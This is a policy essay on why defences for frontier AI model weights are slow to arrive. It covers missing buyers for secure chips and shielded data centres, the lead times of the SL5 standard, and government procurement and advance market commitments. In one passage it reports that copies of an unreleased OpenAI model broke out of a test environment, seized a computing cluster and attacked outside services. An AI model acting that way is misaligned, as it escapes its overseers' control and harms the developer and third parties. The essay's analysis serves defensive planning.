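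A vendor has less reason to invest in a defense that also depends on another vendor's work. Suppose that a developer would pay $100 million for protection against side channels, but only if the chip maker disguises the chip's power use and the operator shields the room. The chip maker and the operator would each spend $30 million and receive half the payment, for a profit of $20 million each. But if one of them thinks the other has only a 50 percent chance of doing its part, its expected income falls to $25 million, which is less than it would spend, so it does nothing. A single contract covering both parts would solve the problem, but whoever writes it has to know enough about both chips and buildings.

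It may also be hard to tell afterwards who was at fault. If an attacker recovers a key, the chip maker can blame the unshielded room, and the operator can blame the noisy chip. Neither can promise the developer that its own product would have prevented the theft.

Harris and Harris describe one component in this gap, the baseboard management controller. This small chip on a server's main board monitors temperature, power and memory errors, and keeps running when the server is switched off. Anyone who controls it has privileged access to the rest of the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's supply, and its controllers are in all of Nvidia's DGX servers. The developer whose weights are at risk would normally have no contract with ASPEED, and a server maker has little reason to pay for a controller that resists foreign intelligence services unless its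 customers ask for one.

Harris and Harris want a simple, easily audited replacement. They suggest that a US defence research agency could fund secure designs while the government guarantees purchases to create demand. The purchase guarantee implies that they do not expect research money alone to bring a product to market.

### What people in the industry say about demand

Harris and Harris come closest to stating the missing-buyer argument directly in their investigation. They write that states are not yet taking the military importance of highly advanced AI into account, which makes even basic security investments hard to justify now, although the equipment takes years to prepare. They predict that secure AI chips will not arrive in time for a national superintelligence project without "unprecedented government incentives". One of their interviewees, a former operator of state cyberattacks,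 said that "AI companies have funds, but not for this". He added that the companies lacked people with the right skills and did not see this kind of security as a priority.

Other evidence in the investigation suggests that buyers often don't know what to ask for. Former special forces operators who toured a data centre found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months with equipment costing $20,000 to $30,000. Harris and Harris redacted the details, but one operator said simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive forms of the attack. These additions needed no $400 million development programme, so the supplier's calculation can't explain why they were missing. Buyers hadn't asked for them because no one had recognised the threat.

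A former OpenAI researcher offered a less charitable explanation. He guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected the government to punish bad security only lightly, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the AI race. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. If he is right, demand is missing because the consequences of weak security are too mild for the buyer, and a better product would not change that.

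The investigation is limited as evidence because most interviewees are anonymous, large parts of the text are blacked out, and it argues for a particular kind of government project. An outside expert, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed with part of its account. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, he said that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property.

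IFP's essay on verification hardware finds demand throughout the industry. Developers want to make credible claims about their models, data-centre operators want to prove that nobody has interfered with a customer's work, and customers want to know which model they are getting. But IFP thinks companies are unlikely to develop the hardware on their own, because none has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives. Both can be true, because a company may want a product without promising to buy it, and a chip maker needs that promise to justify the investment to its finance department.

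Nevo does not list a lack of orders among his reasons for weak security. But he proposes that US agencies release some of their anti-tamper technology, which could make an order unnecessary in the supplier's example. If the release cut the cost of development from $400 million to $250 million, the chip maker would break even with only its 25 percent chance of sales.

In their talks, practitioners disagree about how much security customers want. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart proposed that governments reward developers for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, which would make sense only if existing incentives were too weak. Bulygin (2025), in *Beneath the Racks*, described a fast-growing AI cloud company that served OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia and offered the secure infrastructure that "their customers demand". Bulygin runs Eclypsium, a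 security company, so he has an interest in saying that demand exists. His example still shows that an operator will buy protection for its servers and chips when it believes that large customers expect it, but it doesn't show whether those customers asked for protection against a state's top-priority operation.

### Confidential computing as a test

Confidential computing isolates data during processing and lets users verify what code a chip is running. It is the best available test of the argument that suppliers do not build security technology without a committed buyer, because it is one of the few protections for model weights that chip makers have already developed and sold.

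Confidential computing began on general-purpose processors, where businesses adopted it to protect their data. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, extending it to graphics processors became possible only in 2023. OpenAI's best-known public request came the following year, when its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* put trusted computing for AI chips first on a list of six security measures and said the measures would take research, investment and commitment. OpenAI wanted to verify each processor cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they were loaded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. The first products were therefore on their way before a frontier developer had publicly asked for them, which counts against the claim that suppliers never move first.

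The chip makers could expect other buyers. In a response to the British government, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) names defence, healthcare and the public sector as main customers, along with companies that own valuable models. It says that regulation, including European rules on the digital resilience of banks, increasingly drives adoption, as does the risk of sharing AI chips with strangers in a cloud. The consortium promotes confidential computing and gives no sales figures, so its response identifies possible buyers but doesn't show how many have bought the technology.

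A broad market can replace a firm order. Suppose that confidential computing also costs $400 million to develop, and that the chip maker can include it in a million chips. If the chip maker is 80 percent sure that ordinary customers will pay an extra $500 per chip, its expected margin is $400 million, and the project breaks even although no customer has committed to buy. Protection against a thousand specialists employed by a state has far fewer potential buyers, and each would have to pay much more.

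Apple, Google and Meta now use the technology in AI services designed to hide users' data even from the company that hosts the machines, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The main attraction is user privacy, with some protection for the weights as a side benefit. OpenAI has shown interest through its job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, which describes a team whose work extends to confidential computing on graphics processors. Tetali is introduced in *Improving Safety with Privacy* as the leader of another OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure.

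Developers can also work around a chip that lacks the feature. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic distinguishes AI chips with built-in support from systems that connect the protected area of a general-purpose processor to the AI chip. The second approach lets a developer start sooner with hardware it can already buy. But a developer that finds it good enough has less reason to press chip makers for built-in protection, so chip makers may underestimate how much their customers would value it.

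Chip makers have continued to improve the products. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin generation, which followed Blackwell, can encrypt data across a whole rack of machines. The article presents this as security for businesses, but their most urgent problems may be much simpler. It cites an IBM survey in which 13 percent of organisations had breaches of AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper AI access controls. A business in that position would gain more from fixing its login system than from a chip that resists physical attack.

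Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, told a security conference that even in commercial use, clusters of AI chips still needed faster ways to verify many processors and manage their keys, along with secure links and better memory protection. She stressed that commercial customers also require good performance and compatibility with their existing code. A chip maker that wants to sell to them will favour protections that barely reduce speed, and may leave out stronger ones that only a few developers would accept.

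The gap is widest for physical attacks, which commercial products are still not meant to stop. The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends confidential computing to customers who don't trust their cloud provider, but the provider's staff can open the server. The consortium warns that connections to AI chips may not be fully protected, and that secrets can leak through logs and debugging tools.

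Basic research already exists on another gap, Blackwell's dependence on a separate general-purpose processor. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory and the general-purpose processor no longer needs to be trustworthy. They describe the approach as promising but list no commercial chip that uses it. A lack of orders could explain the delay, but so could the time needed to turn a research design into a product.

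Developers have some power to create the demand themselves. In its security principles for partner countries, OpenAI says that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments. A data-centre operator that wants to host those models would have to meet OpenAI's requirements, and could order better hardware to do so. But operators would invest on that basis only if OpenAI stated in advance which protections it will require and how much capacity it will rent from those who install them.

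## Why years of development time make waiting costly

OpenAI could publish such requirements this year or in three years. A buyer that shows demand late waits only for delivery if the product already exists, but must also wait for the design, testing and first production run if nobody has developed it. For SL5, the lead time between deciding to obtain a protection and having it work seems to be years.

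Nevo writes in an essay for IFP that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work was probably about three years late. Neither breaks their estimate down by task. Both work on SL5, so they have an interest in an early start.

### What the SL5 standard asks for early

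Thiergart and colleagues limited version 0.1 of their standard, dated March 2026, to things a company must plan years ahead: buildings, hardware and its organisation's skills. They left most ordinary controls for later versions. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months, so anything that takes longer to put in place must exist before a company makes that choice. The draft gives no lead time for any single measure, but the measure itself usually makes clear why it would be slow.

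Chips are the clearest example. Each AI chip in the zone that holds the weights must be able to prove its identity with a secret key, which the manufacturer can burn into tiny fuses on the chip. The chip must also use keys embedded at the factory to reject any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed. No software update can add these features to a chip already in use. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a customer cannot retroactively influence a chip maker's plans. Suppose a chip takes three years to develop and the chip maker settles each new generation's features once a year. If a customer makes a request a month too late, the three years of development won't start for another 11 months.

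Buildings take a long time to develop because the protection is part of the structure. The walls, floor and ceiling around the protected machines must form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and pipes and cables must pass through without compromising it. Thiergart and colleagues want radio shielding designed into the construction as far as practical. They also want companies to consider fences and controlled areas around the protected rooms when choosing a site, which they do before building anything.

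A new site needs electricity too. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* says that GE Vernova, the world's largest maker of gas turbines, is reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and that permits for power plants and transmission lines can take years. A developer that decides in 2028 to build a separate secure site would have to wait behind existing turbine orders and could wait years for permits.

Operators also have a strong reason not to delay a building to wait for a security specification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre and estimated that opening a year late would cost it more than $500 million over its life. If the loss is proportional to the delay, stopping for three months to add shielding would cost about $125 million on top of the price of the shielding. The same specification would cause no delay if it arrived while the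 site was still waiting for power.

Vetting staff takes time because it happens one person at a time. The draft uses five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest may enter the protected rooms without an escort. They fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews them and their references. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so staffing one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. That requires at least nine full-time employees, before holidays and illness. If a company needs 300 people at the upper levels and can vet 15 a month, vetting them all will take 20 months.

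Government clearances may not be faster. Thiergart said in her talk that the US process was too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against a top state service. If it can't, companies may need new legal powers, and the lead time would then include passing a law.

Even the computer network requires early decisions, because the draft physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The draft leaves the limit open. At 1 megabit per second, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take about 185 days. But researchers also send data out of those machines all day, so the developer has to reorganise its work to send much less. Programmers could no longer try out code interactively on those machines either, since all code must be tested and signed first. A company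 that discovered these problems after putting SL5 into effect would have to pause its research while it solved them.

No one can predict how long companies will need to meet the draft's requirement to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, such as training examples that plant a backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that research breakthroughs are necessary.

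### How delay adds to exposure

A simple example shows how much a late start can add to the time a company spends unprotected. Suppose protection takes three years to develop, and the need for it is equally likely to arise at the end of any of the next six years. A company that starts now is ready at the end of the third year. It is unprotected for two years if the need arises at the end of the first year, for one year if it arises at the end of the second, and not at all if it arises later. The chance of being caught unprotected is two in six, and the expected time unprotected is (2 + 1)/6, or half a year.

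| When work starts | Chance of being unprotected when the need arises | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Now | One in three | 0.5 years |
| In one year | One in two | 1 year |
| In two years | Two in three | About 1.7 years |
| In three years | Five in six | 2.5 years |
| When the need arises | Certain | 3 years |

The middle rows assume that the company keeps to its schedule even if the need arises earlier. If the company instead started at once when the need arose early, a planned delay of two years would mean 1.5 years of expected exposure instead of 1.7. On a fixed schedule, each further year of delay adds more expected exposure than the one before, because the need is more likely to arise before the protection is ready.

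If the company does the first two and a half years of work in advance and leaves the last six months until the need arises, as the Task Force proposes, its expected exposure is 10 months. That is four months more than if it had deployed everything in advance, but over two years less than if it had waited to start. The company would always be unprotected for at least six months unless it had some warning, and with six months' notice it would do as well as a company that had deployed everything.

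Real dates are much less certain than the example suggests. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 is mainly for protecting a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. IFP (2026) notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect such automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by the research organisation METR has AI doing over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If the company leaders are right, protection that arrives in 2029 is late. If METR's date is closer, a developer could start in 2028 and still be in time. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after automated research.

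Warnings can also come too early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House science office that March, suggested that possibly only one to two years remained until companies might want to deploy SL5. A developer that rushed to meet the earlier date would have built its facilities before the first draft of the standard existed.

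### Retrofitting

Upgrading existing data centres when the need arises would be the cheapest way to avoid a long lead time, but it suits only parts of SL5. A company can put shielded racks into a hall that is already in use and install encryption equipment where cables leave a building. But it can't replace a hundred thousand chips with better ones until somebody has designed and made them. Shielding a finished hall means opening its walls and rerouting its pipes and cables, probably with the machines switched off.

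Nobody seems to have published a study of how many existing buildings could be upgraded. IFP wants the US government to find out by surveying public and commercial facilities, as part of a wider feasibility study. In its comments, the Institute for Security and Technology raised the related idea of building large data centres so that they can be retrofitted later. An operator could leave room for shielding and guarded entrances, and route the pipes so that a barrier could go around them. This would add less to a building's cost than full protection would, but somebody would still have to tell the operator what the barrier will look like before construction starts.

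RAND offers the strongest evidence that lead times may be shorter than advocates of SL5 fear. Its August 2026 design for secure data centres relies on strict separation of systems, devices that let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND concludes that companies or governments could build such centres today with proven technologies, although two years earlier it had said SL5 was not yet possible. The centres would only run finished models, on fixed software and with limited connections and physical access. A developer could use one to secure a dangerous model, but could not train the next model there or let researchers experiment freely.

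RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so even a centre made of proven parts would not be available at short notice. But its design suggests that running a finished model securely is mainly a matter of construction and money. The argument about lead times therefore applies mainly to secure training and research, which still depend on technology that nobody has developed.

### The case for waiting

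Economists have a well-developed theory of when a firm should put off an investment that it cannot undo. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed that a project can be worth more than it costs and still not be worth starting yet, because a firm that waits may learn that it would have lost money. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a simpler version in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can pay I at any time for a project whose value V fluctuates. It should invest only when V reaches:

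V* = [β / (β − 1)] × I

The number β is larger than 1 and depends on the interest rate r, the size of the fluctuations σ, and the return δ that the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

If r and δ are both 4 percent a year and σ is 20 percent, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If δ, which is what the firm gives up by waiting, is 12 percent a year instead, β rises to about 5.4 and the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.23 times its cost. In security, δ is the value of the protection a developer goes without each year. A developer that thinks nobody will target it for a decade has a low δ and good reason to wait.

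SL5 fits the theory in one important way, because much of the early spending could be wasted. Thiergart and colleagues list many open questions, including how strong the rack shielding must be and whether the weights need their own rack, room or building. A company that shields a whole building in 2027 might learn in 2028 that shielded racks would have been enough.

However, the simple version of the theory assumes that the project starts earning money as soon as the firm invests. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange dropped that assumption in *Investment Lags* (1996) and found that when a project takes years to complete, uncertainty can make it better to invest sooner. A firm that waits for good news has nothing ready when it comes, and a firm that has already started can abandon the project if the news is bad.

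The lead-time example can show where the balance lies. Suppose the first two years of work cost $400 million, and there is a chance w that the specification then changes so much that the company has to start again. In that case it has wasted the money and is no further ahead than if it had waited for two years. Otherwise its early start has saved about 1.17 years of expected exposure. If each year of exposure costs X, starting now is better when:

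(1 − w) × 1.17X > w × $400 million

If the chance of wasted work, w, is 50 percent, starting now is worthwhile only if the expected loss from a year of exposure, X, is above about $340 million. Suppose an unprotected developer faces a 10 percent chance each year of a theft that would cost it $1 billion and cost everyone together $10 billion. The developer's own expected loss is then $100 million a year, so it should wait, even though the expected loss to everyone together is $1 billion a year, which is enough to justify starting. The developer would start now only if w were below about 23 percent, but if it counted everyone's losses, it would start at any w below about 74 percent.

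Before spending $400 million, a company can start with small projects that would be useful under any specification, such as finding out which of its software fails on an isolated network. Each project also reduces w for the larger spending that follows.

### What AI could speed up

The other argument for waiting is that AI may soon do much of the work. If a model in 2028 can do a year of security engineering in a month, paying people to do it in 2026 looks wasteful. This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others, and the table gives a rough sorting, inferred from what each task involves.

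| Task | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and rewriting software | Most of the work | Human review, tests on live systems |
| Adding security features to chips | Design and error checking | Manufacture, the wait for a new chip generation |
| Detecting hidden attacks in data | Running experiments | Possibly everything, as no known method is good enough |
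| Shielding buildings | Drawings and simulations | Permits, power, construction, inspection |
| Vetting staff | Searching records | Interviews, legal powers |

Evidence from 2026 supports the first row best. IFP's report on automation cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent. Two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time, between five and seven days. The project was research without a set method, though it was not security engineering. In July, several copies of an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Models that skilled at breaking into systems could also help a developer find flaws in its own.

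IFP also promotes using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors. It suggests that a dedicated organisation could secure the most important code libraries before 2030. IFP therefore allows several years even for a task that suits AI well.

The other rows have much less evidence. Anthropic had its own models to help with its high-security research prototype, which still took about six months, partly because more urgent work delayed it. Nobody in these cases measured how much AI could speed up making a protected chip or finishing a shielded building.

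Suppose a three-year project has 12 months of design and programming followed by 24 months of manufacture, construction and vetting. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes about 25 months instead of 36. A company that waits two years for such an AI finishes after about four years, a year later than if it had started immediately without it. To finish no later despite the wait, it would need AI that cut the whole project to 12 months. The company would do better to order the physical items with long delivery times now and leave the programming for better models.

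Relying on future AI is also risky because a model that could design most of SL5 would be among the models that most need its protection, and thieves could steal its weights while it was still working on the design. Better AI also helps attackers, and Nevo expects them to use new tools sooner than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve theirs before installing them. The developer would also have to trust the model's work. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could craft inputs to mislead AI systems that review or harden code, and they count compromised or misaligned models among the threats that SL5 has to address. People would have to check the most critical parts, which would reduce the time saved.

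### Preparing without switching on

Preparing for SL5 takes money and engineering time, but a developer's researchers can work at full speed until the developer switches the protections on. Until then, a rival that skips the preparation saves that money and time but gains no advantage in research speed. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed that the government support the preparation and leave the decision to deploy to the companies.

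Preparation is still expensive because the items with the longest lead times are physical. For a shielded building to be available in 2029, somebody has to build it first. The preparations also need upkeep. Under the draft standard, a company rescreens its most trusted staff every 13 months, and whenever it buys a new generation of chips or rewrites its software, it has to check that the protections still work. The company would pay for all this, but outsiders would receive most of the benefit, and rivals could copy the easier parts.

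The option's value also depends on how likely the company is to use it. Suppose preparation costs $300 million and SL5 would be worth $1 billion to the company if its rivals switched it on too. If they did not, the company would leave its own protections off to avoid falling behind. If the company thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rivals will join in, the option is worth $250 million and the company should not buy it. If an agreement or a law raised that chance to 60 percent, the option would be worth $600 million. A rule that takes effect only in 2029 could therefore give companies a reason to start preparing in 2026, if they believed then that governments would enforce it.

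## Government as customer and funder

A government can create demand for security technology without making it compulsory. As a buyer of AI, it can require its suppliers to protect their models. It can also promise to buy a product that nobody has built yet, fund research, or offer companies other benefits, such as faster power plant permits, in return for better security. Each method removes a different obstacle. A research grant pays engineers to develop the technology, but the company still needs a customer, and revenue from a government purchase usually comes too late to fund development.

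### Security terms in defence contracts

In December 2025 the US Congress wrote AI security into its yearly defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the provision that matters most to developers, directs the Secretary of Defense to set cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires and to make contractors follow them. The standards must deal with disloyal staff, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, and the things they must protect include model weights. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command.

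A security requirement in government contracts reduces developers' fear of falling behind competitors, because every developer that wants the contract has to meet the same terms. The requirement can also reach suppliers. A developer that must protect its weights to keep a contract will ask for that protection when it rents machines, and the operator of those machines will ask the chip maker for it.

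Lawfare, a publication on national security law, expects the standards to become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. So far they are a weak sign of demand, because the law gives no detailed specification, quantity or delivery date. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract terms. The department only had to plan a timetable and update Congress by 16 June 2026. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which would allow much milder terms.

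The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes three related provisions. The last column of the table is an inference from what each provision covers.

| Section | What it requires | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all AI used in the Defense Department | Indirect, through what the department is willing to use |
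| 1533 | A team to set common tests and security requirements for AI models | Could become a condition of sale |
| 6601 | National Security Agency (NSA) guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states | Advice only |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) does not bind any company, but developers could learn something from its guidance about the secret attacks that a chip specification has to cover. The guidance may be classified or unclassified. A classified version could be more specific, but fewer engineers could read it.

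An early draft of the act would have created a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the final act lists no such partnership, though Section 1513 requires the Secretary to consult industry and academia.

Section 1513 has become harder to put into practice since it passed. Congress wanted the new framework to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking defence contractors' security. CMMC goes back to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, but its first phase began only on 10 November 2025, according to the Defense Department's information technology office (DoD CIO). The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the move to the second phase in a memorandum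 dated 13 July (Department of War, 2026). Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, said in a department announcement that the decision kept a strict baseline while removing "paralyzing costs".

Contractors still have to protect the department's information, and the suspension does not repeal Section 1513. But the AI rules are meant to extend a scheme that has now stopped at its first stage. The second phase was due to begin on 10 November 2026, and companies that had paid to prepare early learned only about four months before that date that they need not have hurried. That may make them slower to prepare for the next requirement.

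The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate failed to open its debate. The House bill would set up a programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes the committee's May draft, which also called for a framework to speed up the security approval and deployment of AI models. Incident reports could eventually show which protections are missing, but neither measure would require a developer to defend its model weights against a foreign state.

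### When the government is a small customer

Nevo puts the value of AI-related federal contracts at $4.6 billion in August 2023, almost 13 times what it was a year earlier. Many kinds of contractors shared that sum, and frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has a government contract worth $200 million a year, including $80 million in profit, and strict security throughout the company would cost $600 million a year. The developer would give up the contract rather than pay for the security. At the same profit margin, it would need government contracts worth $1.5 billion a year to cover that cost.

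The developer could instead set up a separate, well-protected site for the government's copy of the model. If that costs $50 million a year, the contract still earns $30 million. The government's copy is then safe, but a thief will target the same weights on the developer's commercial servers.

To prevent this, the requirement has to cover every copy of the model. Section 1513 could be read that way, since it covers the parts involved in developing and deploying a system that the department acquires. But it also calls for rules narrowly tailored to what each contractor develops, stores or hosts. If it is read broadly, developers that sell little to the department may stop selling to it, but a narrow reading leaves most copies exposed. Under either reading, the rule doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research and never sells to the department.

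Even a small protected site may be useful to suppliers, because it could provide the first firm order that makes a new chip worth developing.

The government may also become a much larger customer. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defence budget. A government that owns the machines can specify the protections in its order, without going through a developer. IFP estimated that a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per processor to build in 2024. At that price, $46 billion would pay for about a million processors. Newer chips cost more, but even 100,000 would be ten times the 10,000-chip order that let the hypothetical supplier break even.

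The money is far from certain. The administration wants Congress to approve it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority, but the House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated". Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even if Congress approves the money, an order for a million processors would help with SL5 only if the contract specified protected ones.

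### Promising to buy a product that does not exist

An advance market commitment deals with the supplier's fear that nobody will buy. In the best-known example, which took effect in 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children.

The commitment had four main parts:

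- **Specification.** A vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of severe infections in the region where doctors would use it.
- **Price.** A company received $7 a dose at first, half of it from the fund, and could charge no more than $3.50 after its share of the fund ran out.
- **Quantity.** Each company promised a yearly supply for ten years, and its share of the fund depended on how much it promised.
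- **Payment.** The fund paid its part as companies delivered doses, and countries had to ask for the vaccine first.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target of 200 million, could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough to add $3.50 to the price of each of about 64 million doses. The company would get the higher price for a little over two years, and would then have to supply another 236 million doses at the lower price. The early payments helped cover the cost of new factories, and the price ceiling kept the vaccine affordable afterwards.

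*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, assessed the results. By then companies had developed three vaccines, and health services had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the commitment, the paper made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such fund. Pneumococcal vaccination in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did.

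They also distinguish between products that are close to market and products that still need basic research. The pneumococcal vaccine was close to market. Rich countries had used one since 2000 and others were in late trials, so the fund mainly had to persuade companies to build enough capacity. That experience is encouraging for shielded server racks, which manufacturers already know how to make, but it is less informative about a tamper-resistant AI chip.

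If the product is unproven, the supplier also bears the risk of failure. Suppose a protected chip costs $400 million to develop and has a 60 percent chance of meeting the specification. A supplier with no other customers needs a promised margin of about $667 million to break even. If it also believes there is a one-in-five chance that the government will back out, it needs about $833 million. A research grant would cost the government $400 million whether or not the chip worked, while a purchase commitment would cost it nothing if the chip failed.

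Small companies may not be able to wait until delivery to be paid. In 2004 the US government agreed to pay VaxGen, a California biotechnology company, about $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with almost all of the money due on delivery. VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Congress then changed the law so that the government could pay developers for reaching milestones before delivery.

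IFP describes a similar failure in energy. NuScale, an American developer of small nuclear reactors, had agreed to sell 26 percent of a planned plant's output to a group of utilities in Utah. When costs rose, NuScale asked the utilities to buy 80 percent, at a price about 50 percent higher, and they refused. Amazon, by contrast, both agreed to buy power from another reactor company, X-energy, and invested $500 million directly in it, so X-energy had money before it had anything to sell.

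### Why security is harder to specify than a vaccine

An intelligence service would study a published specification for a chip and look for a way round the test. If the test covered attacks through power use and radio waves, the service would look for a third route. Doctors do not face this problem when they compare people who received a vaccine with people who did not, because bacteria evolve but do not study the test.

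A government could ask a team of specialists to attack each chip before paying for it. Suppose half the submitted designs have a serious flaw, and the team detects 70 percent of the flawed designs. All the sound designs pass, and so do 30 percent of the flawed ones, so about 23 percent of the chips that pass would be flawed. With three teams working independently, the share would fall to about 3 percent. But specialists who trained in the same places and use the same tools tend to miss the same flaws, so the real improvement would be smaller.

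The buyer could hold back part of the payment until the chip had been in use for several years. This would reward lasting protection, but only if somebody noticed any theft. The supplier would also have to wait for the rest of its money until after the chip had stopped being competitive.

A commitment would therefore probably work best for the measurable parts of SL5, such as radio shielding. Payment for a tamper-resistant chip would depend on experts' judgement, and a supplier would want to know in advance who the experts were and how to appeal their decision.

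### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

Britain already has an advance market commitment for AI hardware. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, raised it from £100 million to £150 million and said the award would follow that summer. The government wants new high-performance chips for inference (running finished models) and will put them into a £750 million public supercomputer. It plans to spend another £250 million on other specialised hardware for the same machine.

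The plan's rationale for the policy is close to the missing-buyer argument. It says many British companies will struggle to get beyond a prototype without credible early customers, and that government can signal demand and provide proof that a product works. It adds that public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance.

However, the commitment is for fast and novel chips rather than protected ones. The plan's separate hardware security research programme has £18 million, less than 2 percent of the plan's £1.1 billion in public and private money. The plan specifically mentions memory security and praises CHERI, a British processor design that blocks whole classes of software attack. CHERI would make it harder to break into the computers around a model, but it is not meant to stop someone who opens the server and probes the chip.

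Five months earlier, the UK government had asked companies and researchers how to protect model weights. Its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint research programme by the technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The eight possible topics include confidential computing that resists side-channel attacks and ways to ensure that a machine runs only approved weights. The programme comes closer to SL5 than the chip purchase does.

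Among other things, the government asked who the likely customers for better security were and how much investment the threat justified. A supplier would want both answers before designing anything. The government also stated that the document was "not a procurement or funding competition", so a company could reply in detail without getting any closer to an order. The government said it would use the answers to choose research priorities and design near-term technical pilots. A supplier could learn from a pilot what a public buyer might want, but it would learn the quantity only from a later purchase.

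### Paying for research and building the facility

Nevo's national programme for the United States starts with research. He wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to extend work it already funds, including TRACTOR, which translates old code into Rust, a safer language. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also fund AI hardware that resists physical attacks. Many companies could use the results, and because the government would pay, no developer would have to finance research for its rivals.

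Nevo wants this research to reach at least level 5 on the government's nine-level technology readiness scale, where a component works in realistic test conditions. Someone still has to turn the component into a finished product, manufacture it and find customers, and those steps are expensive for a chip.

Britain's experience with CHERI shows how long the remaining steps can take. From 2019 the government put £70 million into a programme called Digital Security by Design, and industry pledged a larger sum. The chip designer Arm delivered a prototype processor in 2022. Four years later, the government's hardware plan still proposes to bridge "the gap between research and commercial integration" in hardware security.

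The next stage of Nevo's programme would give suppliers a customer. The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Engineers could test individual protections there, and agencies could use the sites for sensitive work. A site could also take in a model in an emergency, if the developer discovered after training that the model was too dangerous for ordinary servers. A site of this kind seems to be the most achievable part of the programme, because RAND's 2026 design relies on proven technologies.

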